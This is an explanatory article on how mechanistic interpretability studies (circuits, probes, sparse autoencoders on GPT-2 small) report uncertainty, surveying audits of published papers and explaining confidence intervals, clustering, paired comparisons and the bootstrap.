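# Statistical reporting and uncertainty in mechanistic interpretability experiments

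## Circuits, probes and sparse autoencoders, and why their results vary

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internals, and not just its answers, explain its behaviour. Researchers look for the parts that do a given job and try to say what those parts compute. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to work from the 1980s on what the units of small networks learn. They give AI safety as a main motive today, since tests of behaviour can miss how a model will act in an unfamiliar situation. The results are measurements, so they vary somewhat when someone repeats the work with new prompts, a new random seed or another reasonable setting, and statistical reporting means stating by how much.

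### One sentence and one small model

The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can illustrate the main methods. The natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. It became a standard exercise after Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, how GPT-2 small performs it. OpenAI released GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in 2019, and much of its appeal to researchers is that it is tiny by present standards.

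The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and each of its 12 layers adds to those numbers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a block called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Activations are the numbers these parts produce on a given input.

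The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Most IOI work measures the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

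### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. On their account, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

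Researchers test such a claim by switching off the rest of the model and checking whether the circuit still works. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact but replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and removes the clue about which name repeats. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. They measure it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. The gap was 0.46 and the full model's score was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of that score.

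Activation patching is the usual way to find the components in the first place. It replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the effect on the output. Take the sentence above as the clean prompt, and as the corrupted prompt the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt while overwriting one head's output with the saved value. The result is often put on a scale from the corrupted score to the clean one:

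$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where LD is the logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John". If it is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after the patch, that head has a recovery of 0.5. The researcher then does the same for every head and averages over many pairs of prompts.

Activations can also be patched in the other direction, from a corrupted run into a clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions can give different results. If the correct answer depends on two heads working together, restoring one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, while breaking either one in a clean run spoils the answer. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer, while breaking one has no effect. A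 researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the circuit.

### Probes

A probe starts from a concept instead of a component. It is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry some information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's long use in language research. For example, a researcher might suspect that GPT-2 small tracks whether the indirect object's name came first or second in the sentence. The researcher collects the 768 activations at the last token for each of a thousand IOI prompts, labels each prompt "first" or "second", fits a logistic regression to most of them and scores it on the rest.

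High accuracy on the held-out prompts shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses, which an intervention such as patching must confirm.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better ones. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In the form that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use for IOI, an activation vector **a** goes through two steps:

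$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_{dec}) + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{dec}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of **f** is the activity of one latent, meaning one learned unit of the SAE, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that goes with it. Training adjusts the matrices **W** and the offsets **b** to make this sum small:

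$$\|\mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalizes latent activity, so that most latents stay at zero most of the time. The researcher picks λ, which sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. There are usually far more latents than activations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), for example, applies an SAE with 24,576 latents to 768 activations in GPT-2 small.

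This training does not refer to concepts such as names or objects, so someone has to look at the text on which a latent is most active and decide what it stands for. The word "feature" is best kept for that supposed concept. Because there are thousands of latents, another language model generally does this work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a model to describe a latent from excerpts on which it was active, then to predict from the description alone how active the latent would be on other excerpts. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

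### From prompts to a published figure

A typical study runs through the steps below, though few studies include all of them. Chance or choice enters at each.

1. *The model.* Its makers trained it once, from one training seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Nearly everyone downloads the same copy of GPT-2 small, so this variation never shows up in the results, however large it may be. That is harmless for a claim about this one network. It matters a great deal for a claim about how language models in general identify indirect objects.

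2. *The prompts.* Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100. With the two possible orders of the names that allows 297,000 combinations before anyone picks a place or an object, and a study uses a random sample of them. The lists and templates are themselves a choice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew 300 prompts from four templates and 29 names. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used a single sentence frame and 16 names. All three studies call the task IOI.

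3. *The corrupted prompts.* Patching can only find parts of the network that deal with the difference between the two prompts. If the corruption replaces Mary and John with Alice and Bob throughout, patching locates where the model represents the names themselves. If it removes the repetition, patching locates whatever depends on a name occurring twice. Some researchers skip the second sentence and add random noise to the clean one, in which case they must also decide how much.

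4. *The metric.* Logit difference, probability and accuracy can rank the same heads differently. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 40 percentage points or by one, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, warn that the metric and the method of corruption can change the interpretation.

5. *The averaging and the cut-off.* Each head now has a score for every prompt. The researcher condenses these into one number, usually the mean, and keeps the heads above some threshold. Wang and colleagues used 2% for one class of heads and call the selection arbitrary. A head at 2.1% gets into the diagram. If fresh prompts put it at 1.9%, it vanishes, although nothing in the network has changed.

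6. *The SAE, if there is one.* It has its own training seed, separate from the model's. It also has hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training: the number of latents, the weight λ, the layer and the text to train on.

7. *The probe, if there is one.* The layer, the token position and the type of classifier are choices. Which prompts land in the training set and which in the test set is usually random.

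8. *The judge model.* Descriptions and their scores depend on which language model does the judging, on the instructions it gets and on the excerpts it sees.

9. *The examples.* A figure has room for a handful of latents or heads. Cunningham and colleagues print one table with the first five latents in the SAE's arbitrary order, and elsewhere present an apostrophe latent that they had searched for. Both are legitimate, but a reader who wants to know what a typical latent looks like should go to the table.

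Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, condense the circuit version of this list into one line:

$$C = \mathcal{A}(\{\hat{S}(e)\}, \Lambda)$$

A selection procedure 𝒜 takes an estimated score Ŝ for every component e, together with a set of hyperparameters Λ, and returns the circuit C. Here, "variance" means the changes in the circuit that come from redrawing the data, and "robustness" means its sensitivity to the method. Prompts and seeds are draws from a distribution, so averaging over more of them reduces their influence. More prompts can't show how the result would change under a different corruption method or cut-off, which requires running the analysis again with that alternative.

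### Four ways to put a number on it

Suppose five prompts give logit differences of 2, 2, 4, 6 and 6. The mean is 4.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single value from the mean. Here it is 2.

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, here 2/4 = 0.5. It can be used to compare the spread of quantities on different scales. But it becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, as it is for any head that has little effect on the task. A mean effect of 0.1 with the same standard deviation gives a CV of 20.

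A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For the mean of these five values, it runs from about 1.5 to 6.5. With 500 prompts and the same spread, it would run from about 3.8 to 4.2, while the standard deviation would still be 2. People often confuse the two, and an unlabelled error bar could show either. An interval also accounts only for the sources of variation that the researcher redrew or modelled as random. If it comes from resampling prompts, it doesn't show how much the result would change with another SAE seed.

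The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two sets as the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union. If one run selects heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) and another selects 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10, they share two of the four distinct heads, for an index of 0.5. The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, but chance alone produces some overlap. Two sets of 26 heads chosen at random from GPT-2 small's 144 would share four or five on average, for an index of about 0.1.

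### Stable, better than chance, and correct

A stable result isn't necessarily a good one. If the indirect object comes first in 90% of a set of IOI prompts, a probe that has learned to answer "first" whatever the input will score about 90%. It will score about the same on fresh prompts from the same source, but this is no better than a constant guess.

A latent can track the model's mistakes far more closely than chance would allow, yet a different latent may rank first on a new sample of prompts. In that case the activations do contain a real signal about the mistakes, but the claim that this particular latent is the best one to examine did not replicate.

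Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested separately for chance, stability and meaning in their search for latents that are more active when GPT-2 small gets an IOI prompt wrong. Testing 24,576 latents at the ordinary 5% significance level could flag about 1,200 by chance even if none were connected with failure, so they tightened the threshold to allow for the number of tests. To check stability, they generated the prompts again from five seeds and looked at whether the same latent came first. To test meaning, they removed the top latent's contribution from the residual stream and checked whether the model's answers improved, as they should if that latent causes the failures.

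Meaning is the hardest of these to settle, because a result can be repeatable and better than chance while the claim based on it is wrong. Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. If a search finds one of them, that circuit will have perfect faithfulness and outperform any random set of heads. The search may also return the same circuit every time. But it would still be false to claim that this circuit is how the model produces the answer, because the model has a second circuit that the search missed.

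Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a high faithfulness score supports a causal claim only under further assumptions. One such assumption is that patching one component does not activate a dormant parallel one. Another is that an SAE's directions are the ones the model uses, rather than one of several equally good ways to decompose the same activations. Lin and Liu want authors to state such assumptions and test at least one. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which researchers can measure and sometimes reduce, from non-identifiability, where several different circuits would fit the evidence equally well even with unlimited prompts.

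## How often published papers report uncertainty

Nobody seems to have counted how many mechanistic interpretability papers report error bars, confidence intervals or results from more than one seed. The available evidence consists of complaints from researchers who know the literature well and a few audits that counted something related.

Méloux and colleagues write that researchers often report circuits without estimating their stability or uncertainty. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call reproducibility "often underreported" and say the field has yet to make it a goal. They also say that papers tend to cherry-pick examples or show a narrow range of inputs, and may omit failures and how many cases the method covers. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments,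 so medical AI developers, for instance, can't certify a finding before relying on it.

These complaints are plausible, but they are not three independent observations. Barez, Lan and Oozeer co-wrote both the survey and the call for auditing. Méloux and colleagues cite a review from 2023, so practice may have improved since. A proper count would require reading hundreds of papers in full. Agents that re-run interpretability studies, like those in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), may eventually reduce that work.

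### Two audits of causal claims

Lin and Liu (May 2026) checked whether published papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, which they call identification assumptions. They chose ten papers by hand, including the IOI paper. One coder recorded how causal each abstract's claim was, whether the text stated its assumptions, whether the authors ran a test that could have refuted the claim, and whether they used a score such as faithfulness in place of the missing assumptions.

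None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support, and three did so with caveats. The other two, both written to criticise existing methods, kept validation scores separate from causal support. Refutation is the category closest to statistical reporting. Three papers analysed how sensitive their conclusions were, and seven did not.

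Lin and Liu acknowledge that their ten hand-picked papers can't give a rate for the field. Their audit also measures something other than uncertainty reporting, so a paper could put an interval on every number and still fail it.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who again found no such section. This is very weak evidence that the papers lack one, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same code for assumptions to 57% of the papers, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Either 19 or 26 papers were counted as using a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements.

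*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the strength of a paper's wording with the strength of its method. It places both on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose three rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same case had something been different. A probe gives evidence of association, and activation patching gives evidence from intervention. Words such as "encodes" and "the circuit" count as top-rung claims because they suggest that the model works this way and no other. A claim has a gap when its wording is on a higher rung than its method, so a claim to have found "the circuit" by patching has a gap of one rung.

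Of 185 claims from 50 papers, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The rate was highest of any type of paper in the 16 on circuit discovery, where an average of 64% of each paper's claims had a gap, compared with 35% in seven papers on applied uses.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation under human oversight. Joshi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63% for the headline share of claims with a gap. They computed it by resampling whole papers, which is sensible because claims in the same paper tend to resemble each other. But the interval accounts only for which papers were sampled and leaves out the large variation due to the choice of judge and prompt. When seven language models coded the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 came out at 42% with that prompt, below the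 interval based on its main annotation.

Other evidence suggests the rate is too high. The annotators coded "may encode" the same as "encodes". The figure falls to 47% if claims whose gap rests only on a conventional verb or the word "the" are counted as gap-free. The checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors also puts "X encodes Y" under association, two rungs below where their codebook puts it, so by the checklist's standard a probing paper that uses "encodes" has no gap.

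Joshi and colleagues rightly warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy, because it measures how a reader could interpret the wording. The rate still matters for uncertainty, since stronger wording needs support from more kinds of repetition. Repeating an experiment on fresh prompts can support "patching these heads changes the answer on IOI sentences", but "this is the circuit" would also have to hold up with a different search method.

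### A larger count from genomics

The biggest audit of interpretability practice comes from another field, genomics. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) searched a database for abstracts on interpretable machine learning in genomics and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They used a Gemini model to extract from the full texts how many interpretation methods each paper used, how its results were validated, and how many successes and failures it reported. One of them checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time.

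Most of the papers (86%) used a single interpretation method. Nearly half validated their results by inspecting them, for instance by checking whether the highlighted stretch of DNA was already known, and under 3% ran a laboratory experiment. Most papers showed one to three successful cases, typically without disclosing whether the authors had examined others.

Zhou, Huang and Li ran five methods on the same trained models, each ranking the positions in a DNA sequence by importance. The two methods that agreed most had an average rank correlation of only 0.37, and the Jaccard index for the 20 most important positions never exceeded 0.5. A paper that used only one of these methods would not reveal this disagreement, however many sequences it covered.

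None of this transfers directly to circuits and SAEs, because most genomic methods score parts of the input without examining the network's internals, and the audit didn't count error bars. But the audit shows that a count on this scale is feasible, which makes the lack of one in mechanistic interpretability harder to excuse.

### What NeurIPS asks about error bars

Many interpretability papers go to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that requires authors to complete a checklist. NeurIPS (2021) introduced the checklist, borrowing some wording from an earlier one on reproducibility. In 2023, one question was whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds, or other information about statistical significance. The organisers expanded this question in 2024, a change the machine learning researcher Ben Recht calls "statistics creep". In *standard error of what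 now*, Recht (2025) has no major objection to the original question, since some machine learning results are stable and others vary wildly.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the longer version. Authors should answer "yes" if they report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should explain how they calculated the error bars and state whether these show the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. They should also state which factors of variability the error bars capture, such as the train/test split, the initialisation or the overall run.

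Under this wording, a researcher can honestly answer "yes" after measuring only one source of variation. For example, one researcher might train three SAEs from different seeds, score them all on the same prompts and report the standard deviation. Another might train a single SAE and bootstrap the prompts.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that it reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. This is more useful than reporting no measure of spread, but a standard deviation estimated from three values is very imprecise. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate.

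The instructions in *paper information checklist* also allow authors to answer "no" with a proper justification, such as computational expense. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) answers "no", stating that all the error bars are much smaller than the effects and every effect is statistically significant. That may well be true, and a difference as large as 90% versus 10% is clear without an interval. But readers can't check the statement without the error bars, or tell from the answer which source of variation they would cover.

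### What the error bars leave out

Leaving out the variance between training runs can make error bars much too short. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning rather than interpretability, repeated the same training recipe and changed only the random seeds. The variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. If the two sources are independent, an error bar based on sampling alone is a little under 60% of the length it should be.

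*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) transfers directions, such as the one that makes a model refuse a request, from one language model to another. It then measures how much of the effect of the second model's own direction each transferred direction recovers. Each model belongs to many pairs, so one unusual model can affect many results. Confidence intervals computed by resampling whole models were two to three times wider than those computed by resampling pairs, and the paper uses the wider ones.

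It also ran the experiments from five seeds. The choice of seed affected the results less than the choice of map between the models, except where there was little data. With only ten questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, average recovery ranged from 14% to 65% across the seeds. The repeats also exposed an accident in the original run, which had used the first few prompts in each set instead of a random draw. For sentiment, these were all positive reviews. This put a kink in the results that someone with only the original run might have tried to explain, but none of the other seeds reproduced it.

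Papers differ widely in what they repeat. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in small language models that their developers had trained from several seeds. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether interpretability methods can correct a language model's errors on medical messages. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained SAEs from several seeds to see whether scores on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, can distinguish them. The table compares these with three papers already mentioned. The six papers are not a representative sample and probably make reporting look better than it is, because a paper that reports no spread has little to include in the table.

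| Paper | What it repeats | Uncertainty it reports | Source of variation covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | Nine training seeds for each of four model sizes, on ten stories | A curve for every seed, with the average | Training seed of the model |
| *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* | Five seeds, with prompt sets of different sizes | Two kinds of 95% interval, plus the range and standard deviation across seeds | Choice of models, choice of pairs, seed |
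| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | Three training seeds in one comparison, one in a larger comparison | The share of variance due to the seed, in the first comparison only | Training seed of the SAE |
| *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* | Three seeds | Mean and standard deviation | Seed |
| *Interpretability without actionability* | 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the results | 95% intervals | Choice of test cases |
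| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Five fresh draws of IOI prompts | Whether the same latent ranks first each time | Choice of prompts |

The number of prompts alone is a poor guide to how uncertain a result is. Wang and colleagues used 100,000 prompts. Even if the logit difference had a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its average would be only about ±0.02. That interval would be correct but nearly useless, because the prompts all come from the same 15 templates and the model comes from a single training run.

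### Reasons for leaving it out

Cost is the most common excuse for not reporting uncertainty, and sometimes a good one. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training language models from scratch, reports a single run because repeated runs are often prohibitively expensive. As a result, interpretability researchers have only one training run of each large model to study.

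The same excuse is weaker for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used three seeds for SAEs trained on 300 million tokens but, understandably, not for its larger comparison, which trained each SAE on 1.5 billion. In the smaller comparison, only 9 of 34 metrics had the same winner under all three seeds, which is good reason to worry about the rankings in the larger one.

Limited compute is almost never a good reason to omit uncertainty across prompts, because a bootstrap reuses scores the researcher already has and usually takes seconds. Even repeating an experiment across models can take little compute if the models are small. Trott ran 36 models, at 16 points in training each, on a 2022 laptop.

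Studying a single model is reasonable when only one copy exists and the claim is about that model alone. A claim about language models in general would rest on a sample of one, and Trott points out that nobody has worked out what a representative sample would look like. In Trott's experiments, heads that attend to the previous token consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps across seeds, but their position in the network varied considerably more. A researcher with only one model could not have told which of these findings would generalise.

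Having only one language model to study doesn't justify training only one SAE, because researchers choose the SAE's seed themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in one large SAE were shared across seeds.

Exploratory work aims to find something worth testing, so researchers shouldn't need ten seeds before they can mention an odd-looking latent. Joshi and colleagues say that they don't want to discourage such work, and Lin and Liu apply their demands only to papers that use causal language. But exploration excuses a missing interval only while the authors present the result as a lead. Once they claim a mechanism in the abstract, readers will take it as a finding. Joshi and colleagues found gaps in 53% of the claims in abstracts and 53% of those elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts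 doesn't seem to be the problem. Even a purely exploratory paper can state in one sentence how many prompts, seeds and latents the authors looked at before choosing what to show.

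## Choosing what to repeat and computing the interval

Before computing an interval, a researcher must use the claim to decide what a repeat of the study would change and what it would keep the same. If the claim is that patching a certain head restores the answer on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, a repeat would use the same model and new sentences, so the interval should come from variation between sentences. If the claim is that GPT-2's training recipe reliably produces such a head, a repeat would also need models trained from new seeds. Testing a claim about language models in general requires several different models.

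The unit of replication is whatever the researcher repeats independently, and the number of units is the sample size. Measuring more things inside one unit describes that unit better but doesn't increase the sample size.

Pseudoreplication is biologists' term for treating related observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and suspected it in another 36% that gave too little detail to tell. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed studies that treated parent animals and then measured their offspring, and found that only 22% replicated the right unit. Ten pups from one treated mother are one replicate of the treatment, because only the mother received it.

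SAE experiments have the same structure, with latents in place of pups. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE at each of two values of λ and compares the autointerpretability scores of 1,000 latents from each. This comparison can show that these two SAEs differ, but each value of λ has a sample size of one, and changing only the seed might produce a difference just as large.

| Claim about | What to repeat | What the interval leaves out |
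|---|---|---|
| One model on one fixed set of prompts | Sampled outputs, if there are any | Other prompts |
| One model on a kind of prompt | Templates, and prompts within them | Other training runs |
| A recipe for training SAEs on one model | SAE training seeds, and prompts | Other language models |
| A recipe for training a language model | The model's training seeds, and prompts | Other recipes |
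| Language models in general | Models from several families, and prompts | Kinds of model not sampled |

The top row is the easy case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Only prediction noise matters for a claim about one fixed set of questions, and a logit difference has practically none because the same prompt gives the same logits.

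Averaging several answers per prompt reduces the prediction noise in experiments that steer a model and sample its text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the reduction in variance for questions whose difficulty is spread evenly. Using four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

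### A handful of seeds

For a mean over *n* independent seeds, the usual choice is the t interval:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation across seeds, and the multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the poor estimate of *s* that a few seeds give. For a 95% interval, *t* is 4.30 with three seeds, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten.

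| Seeds | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 *s* |
| 5 | 1.24 *s* |
| 10 | 0.72 *s* |

Two extra seeds halve the interval, which makes them the most worthwhile addition in this table. With only two seeds in total, the half-width is 9 *s*, which is too wide to be of much use.

Suppose three SAEs trained with different seeds score 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 on a benchmark. The mean is 0.84, the standard deviation *s* is 0.04, and the 95% *t* interval runs from 0.74 to 0.94. Many papers would report 0.84 ± 0.04, using the standard deviation, or 0.84 ± 0.02, using the standard error. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, such ranges from three seeds contain the true mean only 77% and 58% of the time, respectively. An interval that uses 1.96 instead of the *t* value contains it 81% of the time.

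Three values are too few to check whether the distribution is normal, so the values themselves are worth printing. They take up no more room than an error bar.

### Accuracies

A probe that gets 47 of 50 test prompts right has an accuracy of 94%. The textbook binomial interval for a proportion is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

which here runs from 87% to 101%. If the probe had got all 50 right, the interval would have shrunk to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval avoids both absurdities:

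$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

It gives 84% to 98% for 47 out of 50, and 93% to 100% for a perfect score.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such intervals on simulated tests with known true accuracy. The textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely both stayed reliable even on small tests. Each takes a line or two of Python, so there is little reason to use the textbook formula for a probe.

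These formulas apply only when every item scores 0 or 1. Miller notes that the Llama 3 technical report used the textbook formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the interval too wide. For logit differences or recoveries, the standard error is the standard deviation across prompts divided by √*n*.

This kind of interval also treats the probe as fixed. Retraining the probe on ten random splits of the same 300 prompts gives some idea of how much the result depends on the split, but the ten results are not independent replicates, because the splits share most of their data.

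### Comparing two things on the same prompts

If two heads, probes or SAEs face the same prompts, the researcher should subtract their scores prompt by prompt and compute the interval from the differences $d_i = a_i - b_i$:

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_a^2 + s_b^2 - 2r\,s_a s_b$$

The correlation *r* between the two sets of scores is usually positive, because a prompt that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. Subtracting cancels that shared difficulty. (With few prompts, *t* replaces 1.96 here too.)

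For example, suppose patching one head has a mean effect of 0.5 over 100 prompts, and patching another has a mean effect of 0.3 over the same prompts. Each effect has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The separate intervals, 0.30 to 0.70 and 0.10 to 0.50, overlap. The interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.48 if the researcher ignores the pairing, but from 0.08 to 0.32 if the researcher accounts for it. Overlapping error bars are therefore poor evidence that two methods perform equally well.

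With equal variances, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*, so a correlation of 0.5 is worth as much as doubling the number of prompts. (Miller gives the saving in that case as a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

### Prompts that share a template

Everything so far assumes independent prompts, and IOI prompts aren't. A model that finds one template easy will probably do well on all the prompts made from it. If each template has *m* prompts and scores within a template have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor called the design effect:

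$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If 100 prompts are built from 5 templates, 20 from each, and the within-template correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 100 prompts then carry about as much information as 9.5 independent ones (100/10.5), and the naive standard error, which treats all 100 as independent, is too small by a factor of 3.2.

Adding prompts from the same templates barely increases the effective number, which approaches a limit of 10 (the number of templates divided by ρ) as *m* grows. Spreading the same 100 prompts over 20 templates would raise the effective number to 33.

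With the standard deviation of 3 assumed earlier for Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, a within-template correlation of 0.5 would widen the interval from about ±0.02 to more than ±1.

The correlation is rarely known in advance, but the clustered standard error estimates its effect from the data:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of prompt *i* in template *c*. The formula adds up the deviations within each template before squaring them. If a template's prompts all deviate in the same direction the sum is large, and if they deviate at random they mostly cancel. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found a standard error three times the naive one. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.1, so the size of the problem is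 hard to guess without computing it.

Published standard errors often seem to ignore dependence between samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that computes clustered and paired confidence intervals for language model tests, using routines that it describes as all decades old.

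Five templates are too few for the clustered formula to be reliable. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that clustered intervals can contain the true value much less often than they should in small samples. They favour checking the intervals with resampling methods, and using a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters instead of a normal distribution.

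When every template has the same number of prompts, the researcher can more simply average the scores within each template and apply the t interval to the five averages, as for five seeds. With a standard deviation of 1 across the 100 prompts above, the naive half-width is 0.20, while the half-width from the template averages is about 0.90. MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend recomputing the result with each template left out in turn, to check whether it depends mainly on one template.

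Prompts from different templates may still share a name. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering for such cases. It adds the variance computed with templates as clusters to the variance computed with names as clusters, then subtracts the variance computed with each template-name combination as a cluster, which would otherwise be counted twice. They caution that its theory is less settled than that of one-way clustering.

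### The bootstrap

Some results have no convenient formula. Recovery is a ratio of averages, for instance, and a circuit is the product of a whole search. The bootstrap handles these by imitating repeated studies:

1. List the independent units. For templated prompts these are the templates.
2. Draw the same number of units at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the prompts belonging to each drawn unit.
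3. Compute the result again from the drawn data, including every step that depended on the data, such as choosing a threshold or picking the top head.
4. Do this many times. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 draws.
5. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If a researcher picks the best of 144 heads and then bootstraps only that head's score, the interval doesn't account for the selection being partly luck. Repeating the search in every bootstrap draw takes far more compute, but it shows how often the search finds the same head or circuit. Méloux and colleagues study circuit stability this way.

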